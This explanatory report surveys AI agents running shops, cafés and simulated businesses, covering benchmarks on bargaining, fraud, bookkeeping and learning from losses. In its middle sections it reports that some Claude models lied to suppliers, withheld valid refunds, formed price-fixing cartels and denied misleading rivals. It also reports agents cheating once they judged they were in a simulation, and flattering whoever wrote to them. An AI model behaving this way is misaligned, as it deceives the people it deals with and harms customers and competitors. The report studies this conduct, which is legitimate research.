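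Luna may also have given way when it agreed to the dismissal. According to LobsterBlog, Luna complied only after the manager had made clear that this was the desired outcome. If so, the episode does not show that Luna had become a firmer manager, since after months of deferring to the employee it was now deferring to its owner. A neutral question from the manager would have been a better test. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

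Andon Labs also compared how different models decide when the interests of staff and the business conflict. LobsterBlog reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 sided with employees in 63% of these scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business in 74%. Either choice can be the better one, depending on the scenario, so these figures don't measure how often the models were wrong. But the gap suggests that leniency varies between models, and that an owner can get a stricter manager by choosing another model.

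### Bargaining and fraud in a simulated market

A simulation can go further than an office prank and measure how much money an agent loses to people who try to exploit it. In *E-Commerce Bench*, suppliers follow fixed bargaining rules, and about a quarter of them are fraudulent. Alibaba's Qwen team led the project and tested Qwen models, so it had an interest in the results, but it has published the code.

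The benchmark scores bargaining by how far the agent pushes an honest supplier's price down from a public reference price towards the lowest price the supplier would accept:

score = (reference price − price paid) / (reference price − lowest acceptable price).

Suppose the reference price is 100 yuan and the supplier would go down to 60. An agent that pays 100 scores 0, and one that pays 60 scores 1. An agent that accepts the supplier's first offer scores about 0.50, which here means paying 80. Claude Opus 4.7, the best bargainer, averaged 0.811, equivalent to paying about 68. Kimi K2.6, the worst, averaged 0.596, equivalent to paying about 76. It accepted opening offers more often than any other model.

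The agents rarely turned down a deal when negotiating with honest suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations ended without a deal. This slightly overstates the agents' compliance, because it excludes the roughly one in nine negotiations that they abandoned.

The next table gives results for nine of the eighteen models. The fraud column shows the share of each agent's order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers.

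| Model | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Bargaining score | Spending with fraudulent suppliers | Repeat-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 0.672 | 18.48% | 1.217 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 0.772 | 3.46% | 1.573 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 0.662 | 5.41% | 1.309 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 0.713 | 6.13% | 0.834 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0.811 | 0.12% | 1.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 0.649 | 14.98% | 1.268 |
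| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 0.777 | 2.13% | 0.918 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 0.596 | 17.22% | 1.548 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.1 | 0.625 | 20.11% | 1.860 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made by far the most money, but only two models spent a larger share of their money with fraudulent suppliers. Both can be true because the fraud column measures spending, not losses. Some fraudulent suppliers inflate their prices but stay within the range an honest supplier might charge, and others deliver most of the goods. An agent can lose some money on such orders and still sell the goods it receives at a profit.

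An agent can detect some fraudulent suppliers from their opening messages, but others only after faulty or incomplete deliveries arrive. No agent could reliably avoid a first order from the second kind, so placing one is not necessarily credulous. The agent has to learn from the outcome, as it does with dishonest clients in YC-Bench.

Repeat orders are therefore more revealing. The agents made 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, and 943 of those involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. The agent gets no message identifying which supplier sent a bad batch, but it has a tool that traces warehouse stock to the supplier. At least some of the agents' apparent trust in these suppliers may therefore be a failure to investigate.

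The last column measures whether agents avoid paying more than the lowest price they have already got from the same supplier for the same item. An agent that pays 8, 9 and then 10 yuan overpays by 1 yuan and then by 2, while one that pays the same prices in reverse order never overpays. The benchmark divides an agent's overpayment on repeat orders by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio of 1 means that the agent did no better than random ordering, and a lower ratio means that it bargained its prices down over time.

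Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash had ratios below 1. The median was 1.369, so most agents tended to pay more as the relationship with a supplier went on. If a supplier has already sold at 8 yuan, an agent can use that to argue against a price of 10, but only if it still has the earlier price. The harness deletes old text, and agents used only 2.1% of their tool calls on their memory notes. The high ratios could come from lost information or weak bargaining, and *E-Commerce Bench* cannot separate the two.

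The fraud figures vary so much between runs that, for 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation across five runs was larger than the average. Small differences in that column therefore mean little, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is harder to dismiss.

### Training to be helpful

Anthropic attributes much of this behaviour to training language models to be helpful. After the first phase of Project Vend, it speculated that this training had made Claudius far too willing to grant requests. After the second, it said the models made business decisions the way a friend who just wants to be nice would. Andon Labs drew the same conclusion from its own machines, calling all its agents very sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with people) and writing that their training as helpful chatbots was often obvious.

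The explanation is plausible because a chatbot usually serves the person it is talking to. In a shop, customers and employees write to the agent, while the owner, who bears the cost, is not in the conversation. The habit of satisfying whoever is present then works against the owner. This would explain the discounts, the refunds and Luna's approval of every leave request.

Training to be helpful explains less well why agents believe false claims. Claudius had no obvious reason to please a fictitious board, and it could have asked for proof while still being helpful. Such training also doesn't explain the Irn-Bru offer, unless it mainly taught the agent to sound accommodating.

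Newer Claude models' behaviour in Vending-Bench seems to contradict the explanation altogether. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the model's instructions in the simulation were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives the model's balance at the end of the year as $8,017.59, about 46% more than that of the previous record holder, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., called the model highly motivated to win and said that it took concerning actions more often than earlier models.

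According to Claude World, an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' post from February 2026, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. The claim got it a 40% price cut, but it was also buying from competitors and placed only one more order with the supplier. The summary also says that Opus 4.6 quoted rival chip prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation and, in its review of the year, listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

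In the version with several competing machines, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent celebrated that its pricing coordination had worked. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

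This is consistent with the helpfulness explanation, because an agent can try to help different people. Claudius may have been trying to help the customers who wrote to it, and Opus 4.6 whoever had told it to maximise the balance. But if helpfulness can explain both giving a refund and dishonestly withholding one, it predicts very little unless we know whom the agent will try to help. To test it properly, a researcher would have to keep the model, instructions and request the same, and change only who makes the request or how it arrives.

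The existing comparison changes much more than that. Claudius and Opus 4.6 were different models with different instructions, and Claudius dealt with real people. Manthorpe adds that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* makes a similar claim about the models in the summer 2026 competition. An agent that treats its customers as characters in a game may cheat them even if it would not cheat a real person. Luna, which had to make a profit in a real shop with real employees, was still lenient months after Opus 4.6 appeared.

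Gizmodo reports that Anthropic removed training focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" before it released Opus 4.8. Andon Labs believes that this training had contributed to the dishonesty of earlier models. The company found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 engaged in only one of these practices, price fixing, and did so less often.

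Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In a post that Backlist collected, Petersson wrote that Anthropic's own documentation for Opus 4.8 explained its worse results, and that robustness against adversarial agents was one of its weaknesses. This suggests that training can change both how an agent treats others and how easily others exploit it. However, the two models probably differed in other ways, and Opus 4.8 also seemed to lose information when it reasoned at length, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

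### Hardness and judgement

An agent that refuses more requests of every kind has become stricter, but no better at judging which ones to refuse. Opus 4.6's handling of refunds looks like this kind of strictness, because the model counted every refund it avoided as a saving, whether or not the customer had a valid claim.

*E-Commerce Bench* also suggests that an agent can be willing to lie to suppliers or take a hard line with staff and still be poor at recognising dishonest suppliers. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both deceptive in Andon Labs' simulations, but in *E-Commerce Bench* Opus 4.6 spent 14.98% of its money with fraudulent suppliers and Opus 4.7 only 0.12%. Opus 4.6 also ranked twelfth of eighteen in bargaining and went bankrupt in two of its five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually sided with the business against staff in Andon Labs' study, placed orders with 31.7% of the fraudulent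 suppliers it approached, compared with 4.0% for Opus 4.7.

Only a tiny share of Opus 4.7's spending went to fraudulent suppliers, even though it approached them roughly in proportion to their numbers. This is good evidence of judgement, because a model that was only cautious would have dropped honest and fraudulent suppliers alike, leaving the share about the same. Opus 4.7 must have told the two apart, either from their messages or from the results of early orders. At least one current model can therefore deal with dishonest suppliers without refusing everyone, in a simulation where fraudsters use five kinds of scam.

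Opus 4.8 spent 5.41% with fraudulent suppliers, about 45 times the share for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found a change in the same direction in its own simulation, so the loss of resistance to fraud was probably real despite the variation between runs. The deceptive tactics returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs of an internal simulation and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. But Fable 5 still spent 3.46% with fraudulent suppliers, so most of Opus 4.7's resistance to fraud did not return.

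Ruthless agents can exploit agents that trust too easily. In the summer 2026 competition, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them. Claude Opus 5 entered similar agreements while secretly lowering its prices, and broke eleven of them. These agreements helped the agent that broke them only if another agent trusted it to comply.

Such tactics also cost an agent less money in a simulation than in a real shop. The sales formula in the original Vending-Bench did not include how the agent had treated earlier customers. If the same is true of Vending-Bench 2, refusing a refund does not reduce later sales. Since only the final balance counts, an agent that rejects every refund claim would then score higher than one that pays the valid ones.

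## Bad bookkeeping and stock control

A shop can lose money because its manager doesn't know what the shop owns, owes or has on order, even if nobody exploits it. *Bookkeeping* means keeping accurate records of cash, stock, debts, open orders and schedules. An agent depends on these records more than a human manager does, because it can't look at the shelves and knows the stock only from a database, a camera image or a message from an employee.

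The records also have to agree with each other. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, approved time off that left nobody to open the shop. Checking the leave requests against the staff rota would have revealed the problem.

### How one forgotten order causes a cash shortage

A bookkeeper can check stock and cash with two identities:

closing stock = opening stock + deliveries − sales − write-offs

closing cash = opening cash + money received − money paid

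A write-off is stock that has spoiled, broken or disappeared. If a count of the shelves doesn't match the recorded stock, either the records are wrong or goods are missing. Comparing the recorded cash balance with a bank statement provides the same check.

Suppose an agent runs a café that opens on Monday with 20 kg of coffee beans and $1,000. The café uses 4 kg of beans and takes in $200 each day, and it owes $900 in wages on Friday evening. Beans cost $20 per kg and arrive three days after the order, and the café pays for them on delivery. On Monday the agent orders 30 kg. On Tuesday evening it sees 12 kg on the shelf, enough for three days. It has no record of Monday's order, so it orders another 30 kg.

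| Monday to Friday | One order | Two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 kg | 20 kg |
| Deliveries | 30 kg | 60 kg |
| Beans used | 20 kg | 20 kg |
| **Closing stock** | **30 kg** | **60 kg** |
| Opening cash | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Money received | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Paid for beans | $600 | $1,200 |
| Paid in wages | $900 | $900 |
| **Closing cash** | **$500** | **−$100** |

With two orders, the café has enough coffee for 15 days but is $100 short for wages. Both columns add up correctly, so the two identities can't reveal the mistake. To catch it, the agent needs a list of orders it has placed but not yet received. On Tuesday evening, the list would have shown 30 kg on the way, for a total of 42 kg.

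### The café with 3,000 gloves

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and that its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. According to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, Andon Labs told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself.

Mona did much of the initial paperwork well. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread. It often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden, but Fortune reports that the café passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities. Most of this paperwork has a clear end, whereas stock control continues every day and each order depends on the earlier ones.

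In the first week, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes these details from a post by Andon Labs.

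The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". The shelf held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and industrial-sized bin bags. Mona had also bought four first-aid kits. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak told the news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

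Hanna Petersson, quoted in Newser, suggests that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. If so, Mona made the same mistake as the agent that ordered coffee twice. Losing the record of earlier orders could well explain why an agent keeps buying gloves when it already has plenty.

A list of past orders would not have prevented Mona from buying the eggs or the tomatoes. It would not have shown that the kitchen lacked a stove. For that, Mona needed a list of the equipment, or it could have asked the baristas before buying the eggs. With the tomatoes, Mona had noticed a real problem with write-offs, but it chose a product that keeps for years and is unsuitable for a fresh sandwich. It could have ordered fewer fresh tomatoes at a time instead.

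The surplus also hurt the café's finances less than its fame suggests. At ordinary wholesale prices, everything on the shelf probably cost a few hundred dollars, a small part of the more than $16,000 the café had spent by May. Gloves and napkins don't spoil, so the café could eventually use them. The bigger worry is that the same agent might also overbuy expensive stock.

The café has since moved to an OpenAI model. A fair comparison of the two models would count both the goods the café throws away or never uses and the days it runs out of something customers want.

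### Showing the agent its records

In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could always see what each item in stock had cost and had better records of orders and deliveries. Anthropic believes a lack of such tools probably caused many of the early problems. This is plausible for the metal cubes and other items Claudius had sold at a loss, because an agent that can't see an item's cost can only guess its margin. But Anthropic did not report how often Claudius sold below cost before and after the change, and some prices stayed strange. The shop sold hats with its own brand name, "Vendings and Stuff", very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't entirely sure why.

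A model that has the stock and order records can sometimes use them better than a fixed rule. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested a system in which a standard formula recommends how much to order and a language model can overrule it. In one run, with a strap top as the product, some orders never arrived. The formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on the way. The model, a version of Gemini, identified some of these orders as lost, recalculated the available stock as 390 units, and ordered 210 more.

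This model noticed that some recorded orders did not exist, whereas Mona forgot real ones. This suggests that current models can reconcile an order list with actual deliveries and that the café's harness may have failed to support this ability. However, the case was chosen to illustrate a strength, and the paper also describes a run in which the model kept revising its demand estimate because it mistook random changes for patterns.

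People are not especially good at stock control either. In a supply chain, each business orders from the next one up, and small changes in what customers buy often cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain. Economists call this the *bullwhip effect*. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found it both in teams of language-model agents and in earlier experiments with people, but the agents' orders varied much less. They varied even less when the agents in a chain could share information.

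That comparison used idealised conditions, with transparent demand, so it gives little evidence about an agent that loses its own records. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) repeated the same simulation many times and found that the agents' orders differed from run to run, and that the differences grew over the weeks and from one facility to the next. An owner who sees an agent order sensibly for a month therefore can't be confident that its later orders will be sensible too.

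### Closing the books

At the end of each month, an accountant *closes the books* by recording every transaction in the right account, comparing the records with bank statements and other documents, and finalizing the balances. Those balances become the opening figures for the next month, so an uncorrected mistake stays in the accounts.

In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, ran AccountingBench, a test of language models on a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

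Most of the drift could come from a steady rate of small mistakes rather than from the models getting worse at accounting. If a model adds an error of 1% of the total every month, always in the same direction, and never corrects it, the books will be 12% off after a year. But Penrose also described erratic behaviour. Models recorded transactions before they understood the source data, struggled to correct them afterwards, and sometimes gave up trying, which led to further errors.

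Public Accountant also describes a test by the software company Digits, which gave 19 models 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. No general-purpose model put more than 70% of the transactions in the right account. The task is difficult because the right account for a payment to Uber, for example, might depend on which card was used. Digits reported that its own product did better, but it has a commercial interest in that result.

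Newer tests help separate arithmetic from the other skills involved. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented companies. Each model had to write *journal entries*, which record how a transaction changes the accounts (buying $600 of beans, for instance, lowers cash and raises stock by that amount). It then had to combine them into a *balance sheet*, a summary of what the company owns and owes.

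In one study, the balance sheet that DeepSeek Chat reported was exactly right in 6.7% of cases. When a program added up the model's own entries instead, the balance sheet was right in 47.3%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points between the two scores. The models often recorded the transactions correctly and then added them up wrongly, which is easy to fix because ordinary accounting software can do the adding.

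Software can't fix every bookkeeping error. One model cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries where it had the right account and amount, and stronger instructions about citations lowered this by only 1.4 points. A wrong invoice may not change the total, but it makes it harder to check later whether the supplier has been paid twice.

Tumpati and colleagues then gave some models automated feedback on how far each balance sheet differed from the model's own entries, without revealing the right answer, and let the models revise their work once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

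The same feedback made smaller models worse at recognising bundles whose documents contradicted each other, where the right response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. Their recognition rate fell by 13 to 52 percentage points. The test had only 23 such bundles, so they missed between three and twelve more than before, but the decline is still worrying. A model told that two totals differ may concentrate on making them equal instead of checking why they differ.

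That habit would be dangerous in an agent running a shop. If the till holds $40 less than the books show, the agent can investigate, or it can enter $40 of "miscellaneous expenses" to make the totals match. The false entry passes every check that only compares totals, and it can hide theft, a wrong refund or a supplier's overcharge. An owner who relies on such checks should also require a document for each adjustment. *FinBalance* shows that pressure to reconcile made some models worse at noticing that they shouldn't invent entries, but it does not show that they invented entries in this way.

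The models in that test were fairly small or set to reason briefly. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 160 month-end tasks in ten fictional companies. The tasks included comparing two sets of records, posting bills and explaining why spending differed from the budget. Accounting experts wrote the tasks, planted contradictions in the files, and listed the points a correct answer had to contain, 13.7 per task on average.

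Claude Fable 5 did best, getting 56.4% of the points right. Each model tried each task eight times. Models answered at most 21.5% of the tasks fully correctly at least once, and at most 2.6% in all eight attempts. The standard is strict, since one missing point counts as a failure, but a business needs its accounts to be right every month and can't choose the best of eight versions.

The models did worst on tasks involving schedules and accruals. An accrual is an expense that belongs to one month although the bill arrives in another. An agent that records expenses only when money leaves the bank will miss accruals, and the month will look more profitable than it was. Luna or Mona could make this mistake with rent, wages or a large order on credit and conclude that the shop can afford something it can't.

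Benchek and colleagues also tried a harness built specifically for accounting. It blocked repeated tool calls, checked the inputs to each tool and let the model run helpers in parallel to read documents. The harness raised the average score by 1.2 points. Spending more on computation helped only models that had been hitting a tight limit, and three leading models did slightly better with a cap of five million tokens than without one.

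The researchers attributed 59% to 79% of the three best models' failures to faulty reasoning. About a quarter were failures to gather information or follow instructions, which a harness can often reduce. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* mentions that a model might find a discrepancy early on, then omit it from the final entry or contradict it.

Mercor and Ramp's test is the best evidence that the setup doesn't fully explain some bookkeeping failures. But its harness left out specialised skills and any way to learn from earlier tasks, so agents might do better with a different one. Both companies also have a stake in the subject, since Ramp has its own accounting agent. Scores also vary a good deal between tests. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026), a vendor's own comparison, the best model missed only about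 one task in six.

In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which asks agents to build financial spreadsheets, the stronger agents made far fewer construction errors than the weaker ones, but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgement. These two kinds of error caused 85% of the stronger agents' faulty attempts and 52% of the weaker agents'. One misreading was to pay staff a full month's salary twice a month. This doubles the wage bill, but every formula in the spreadsheet can be correct and the cash identity will still hold.

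### When the score hides the problem

The designers of a simulation can miss bad stock control if they score the wrong thing. In the original Vending-Bench, an agent's net worth included unsold goods at the price it had paid for them. By that measure, the café with one coffee order is worth $1,100, with $500 in cash and $600 in beans. The café with two orders has $1,200 in beans and is $100 short, so it is also worth $1,100, although only the first café can pay its staff.

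Bad bookkeeping and stock control affected the results. Seven of the ten runs that Backlund and Petersson made with their two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, increased the agent's net worth, but only one ended with more cash than the starting $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made that run, though it was not the one with the highest net worth. The human participant ended with about as much cash as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model's average net worth was more than two and a half times the human's.

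In its highest-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet carefully tracked the units in the machine but based its orders on that count alone. When stock there ran low, the agent ordered more goods instead of refilling the machine from storage, so the storage kept filling up.

There is a case for counting unsold stock in an agent's score, because buying goods for a busy week doesn't make a shop poorer. But the goods are worth what the agent paid only if it can sell them, and most of these agents stopped selling long before the run ended. Vending-Bench 2 scores only the money balance, which avoids this problem but gives the agent a reason to let its stock run out near the end of the year.

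A good final balance can also hide how the agent reached it. *BizAgentBench* has agents handle 50 financial tasks for business customers. Researchers at Peking University and the payments company Ant International built the benchmark from the company's procedures. It checks separately whether the agent reached the goal, followed the required process and avoided prohibited side effects.

In one task, a customer has $60 in an account and must keep at least $20 there at all times. An agent immediately pays a $60 bill, which empties the account. After a refund of $18.66 and a correction of $50 arrive, the agent pays another $40, leaving $28.66. The agent has made both payments and the final balance is above the minimum, but it broke the rule when it emptied the account. If this happened to a real shop, the bank might reject a rent payment due before the refund and correction arrived.

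| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% |

The gap between the columns is small for the best models and larger for Qwen3.8-27B. Many of the hidden violations were harmless. Qwen3.8-27B reached its goal but broke a rule in 14 of 150 runs. In eight of those, it tried to act before the customer had approved, and the software blocked the action. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goal but broke a rule in only five runs, but in four of them the balance did fall below the required reserve.

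More often, the agents did not finish the job at all. They were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Sol completed only 40% of the tasks correctly in all three of its attempts. Much of the difficulty seems to be collecting and keeping the facts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3% to 50% when it was given the relevant company documents, and to 70% when it was instead given everything the customer knew at the start, so that it no longer had to ask.

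A shop owner can similarly give the agent the lease, payroll dates, equipment list and open orders on the first day. Even with that help, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would still have failed three in ten tasks in the tests.

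## Failure to learn from losses

A business can survive an unwise discount or a bad order if its manager doesn't repeat the mistake, but many agents do. In *E-Commerce Bench*, for instance, most agents paid a supplier more the longer they dealt with it.

To learn from a loss, an agent has to notice it, find its cause, record a rule that would prevent another like it, recall the rule when a similar situation comes up, and follow it.

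| Step | An agent that failed at it |
|---|---|
| Notice the loss | Claudius priced metal cubes without checking what they cost |
| Find the cause | Gemini 3 Flash failed 12 jobs for dishonest clients and never changed its routine |
| Record a rule | Two-thirds of the runs in YC-Bench noted no client to avoid |
| Recall the rule | Luna forgot the attendance policy in its own handbook |
| Act on the rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved to take one job at a time, then accepted four |

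People do much of this learning without trying, because experience changes their brains. A loss doesn't change a deployed language model, because its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, normally stay fixed after training. Any lesson has to reach the model as text, either because the loss is still in its context window or because the agent wrote the lesson in its memory notes and rereads them.

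A weakness at one step can waste the work done at the others. If an agent completes each of the five steps 80% of the time, and failures are independent, it learns from 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its losses. Perfect notes would make recording and recalling certain, but the agent would still learn from only 0.8³, or about 51%.

### Claudius's prices and discounts

Claudius rarely changed prices in response to sales. Anthropic mentions only one time in the first phase when Claudius raised a price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin.

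Claudius may not have noticed its losses on the metal cubes, because its setup didn't yet let it see what each item had cost.

Claudius charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, but the agent did not change the price or stop stocking the drink. It could have done either without remembering anything for weeks, so this was a failure to act on new information rather than a failure of memory.

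It is harder to tell why Claudius resumed offering discount codes only days after announcing it would eliminate them, because Anthropic does not report whether the plan was in the agent's notes. If it wasn't, Claudius may have forgotten the plan by the time another customer asked for a discount. If it was, Claudius either didn't read it or gave in anyway, and better notes would not have helped. Anthropic called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase and suggested having the agent reflect on its business results in a structured way.

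### Dishonest clients in YC-Bench

YC-Bench, from April 2026, is the most direct test of whether agents learn from losses. The agent runs a start-up with six clients. About a third of them are secretly dishonest, and their jobs at least triple in size after the agent accepts them. The agent only has to identify about two clients, but dishonest clients offer competitive pay, so an agent that simply takes the best-paid work will keep going back to them.

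The agent can run a command that lists how many jobs it has completed and failed for each client, so it doesn't have to remember every failed job. Its instructions warn that some clients are unreliable and tell it to check this list.

Only three of the twelve models that He and colleagues tested made a substantial profit, each finishing with more than $1 million on average. Two others made smaller profits, and the remaining seven finished below the starting $200,000. Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

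He et al. attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to a failure to detect dishonest clients. No whole number out of 14 comes to 47%, so they must have used a different count or divided some bankruptcies between several causes. Either way, many companies failed for other reasons. Agents often assigned too few employees or the wrong ones to a job, although they could look up the amount of work and each employee's speed.

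Half of the models accepted dishonest jobs more often than if they had chosen at random. The three best models accepted them about a quarter as often as the next best model did. These models recorded in their notes that the work grew after they accepted a job, and they wrote explicit rules against the clients responsible. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes didn't mention any client to avoid.

Only six of the 30 runs whose notes were analyzed had a list of preferred clients. Such a list helps because a client's trust grows with each completed job and can eventually halve the work on later jobs. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early and were pulling ahead after about 60 days.

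An agent can make money without learning from its losses. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn. It failed all 12 jobs it accepted from dishonest clients, but its work for honest clients earned enough to cover the losses. It finished with $394,000 on average and never went bankrupt.

### Rules that agents wrote and then broke

The agent in YC-Bench sees its scratchpad at every turn, so when it breaks a rule written there, it has usually failed to act on the rule rather than forgotten it.

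In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on turn 7 that it should take one job at a time. It also wrote a correct formula for checking a deadline, dividing the amount of work by the employees' combined speed. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven open jobs and at one point had 16. Employees who work on several jobs split their time, so a team that could finish one job in 20 hours needs 140 hours to finish seven of the same size. The agent also stopped updating its notes, which still listed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

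The instructions may have contributed, because they called for every agent to run several jobs at once when possible, which contradicts Sonnet 4.6's own rule. But they did not call for skipping the deadline check, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only two open jobs under the same instructions.

Grok 4.20 correctly predicted that it would go bankrupt but did little to prevent it. It noted that it had one month of money left and named a client to avoid. With six days left, it accepted a job from a different client, for whom it had never successfully completed a job. That record gave it no reason to expect payment, so the job was a poor choice even for a company with little to lose. It also left a job open for 81 days without finishing or cancelling it.

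Opus 4.6, the most successful model, also accepted a job from a client it had blacklisted in one run. But it mostly followed its rules, so current models can learn from this kind of loss at least sometimes.

### Do notes cause success?

He and colleagues found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The table shows six of their twelve models.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Scratchpad entries per 100 turns |
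|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

The rank correlation between final funds and how often a model wrote notes depends heavily on the three best models. It is about 0.66 across all twelve models but about 0.33 among the other nine, which could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but earned far less.

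The YC-Bench experiments did not include runs without a scratchpad, but other researchers have changed an agent's memory while keeping the model the same. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored general rules from earlier tasks did better than a basic agent without such a memory. This is good evidence that notes can improve an agent's performance.

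Agents that stored raw records of their actions and results did better still in seven of the nine combinations. One possible reason is that following a wrong rule can produce records that seem to support it. Suppose an agent concludes from one slow week that nobody wants cola. It stops stocking cola, sees no cola sales, and later draws the same conclusion from its records, even if someone has deleted the original rule. Wang and colleagues recommend that the agent keep the raw records, write fresh advice for each task and then discard that advice. On the science tasks, this design raised one model's success rate to 53%, compared with 44% for raw records alone, 34% for stored rules and 27% for the basic agent.

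Results elsewhere are mixed on whether memory helps agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that adding a memory scaffold on long tasks helped none of ten models and made six worse. But a survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), describes an experiment on tasks that depended on earlier sessions, in which an agent completed more than 80% with active memory and about 45% when researchers replaced that memory with a long context window. Notes probably help most when the agent has no other way to get the information, as in a business that runs for months.

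The agent also has to see the relevant notes at the right time. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how a fact can remain in the context window but stop influencing what an agent does. In its experiments, a second agent, running on Opus 4.6, kept notes and occasionally sent the first one a reminder. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on command-line tasks rose from 37.6% to 45.9%. Some of that gain may come from a stronger model's help, since Opus 4.6 gained only 2.4 percentage points from the same system. Selected reminders also worked better than showing the agent all the notes, as the YC-Bench harness does.

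### The gap between knowing and doing

Researchers call the failure to act on correct knowledge the *knowing-doing gap*. The term predates *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which measured the gap in Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small model. The model chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, using a standard formula that balances trying new options against repeating good ones. Its calculations identified the right option in 89% of cases, but it often chose the option with the best rewards so far instead.

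*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a similar failure in poker. The agent had to state its chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, and the rule for deciding. In about a third of its errors, the stated inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them. In one hand, the agent put its chance of winning at 42% and the rule was to raise above 21.7%, but it played more cautiously because it considered the hand weak.

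*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested the gap in a business. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It has to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports and explain every order in writing. Another language model checks whether the explanation names the real problem.

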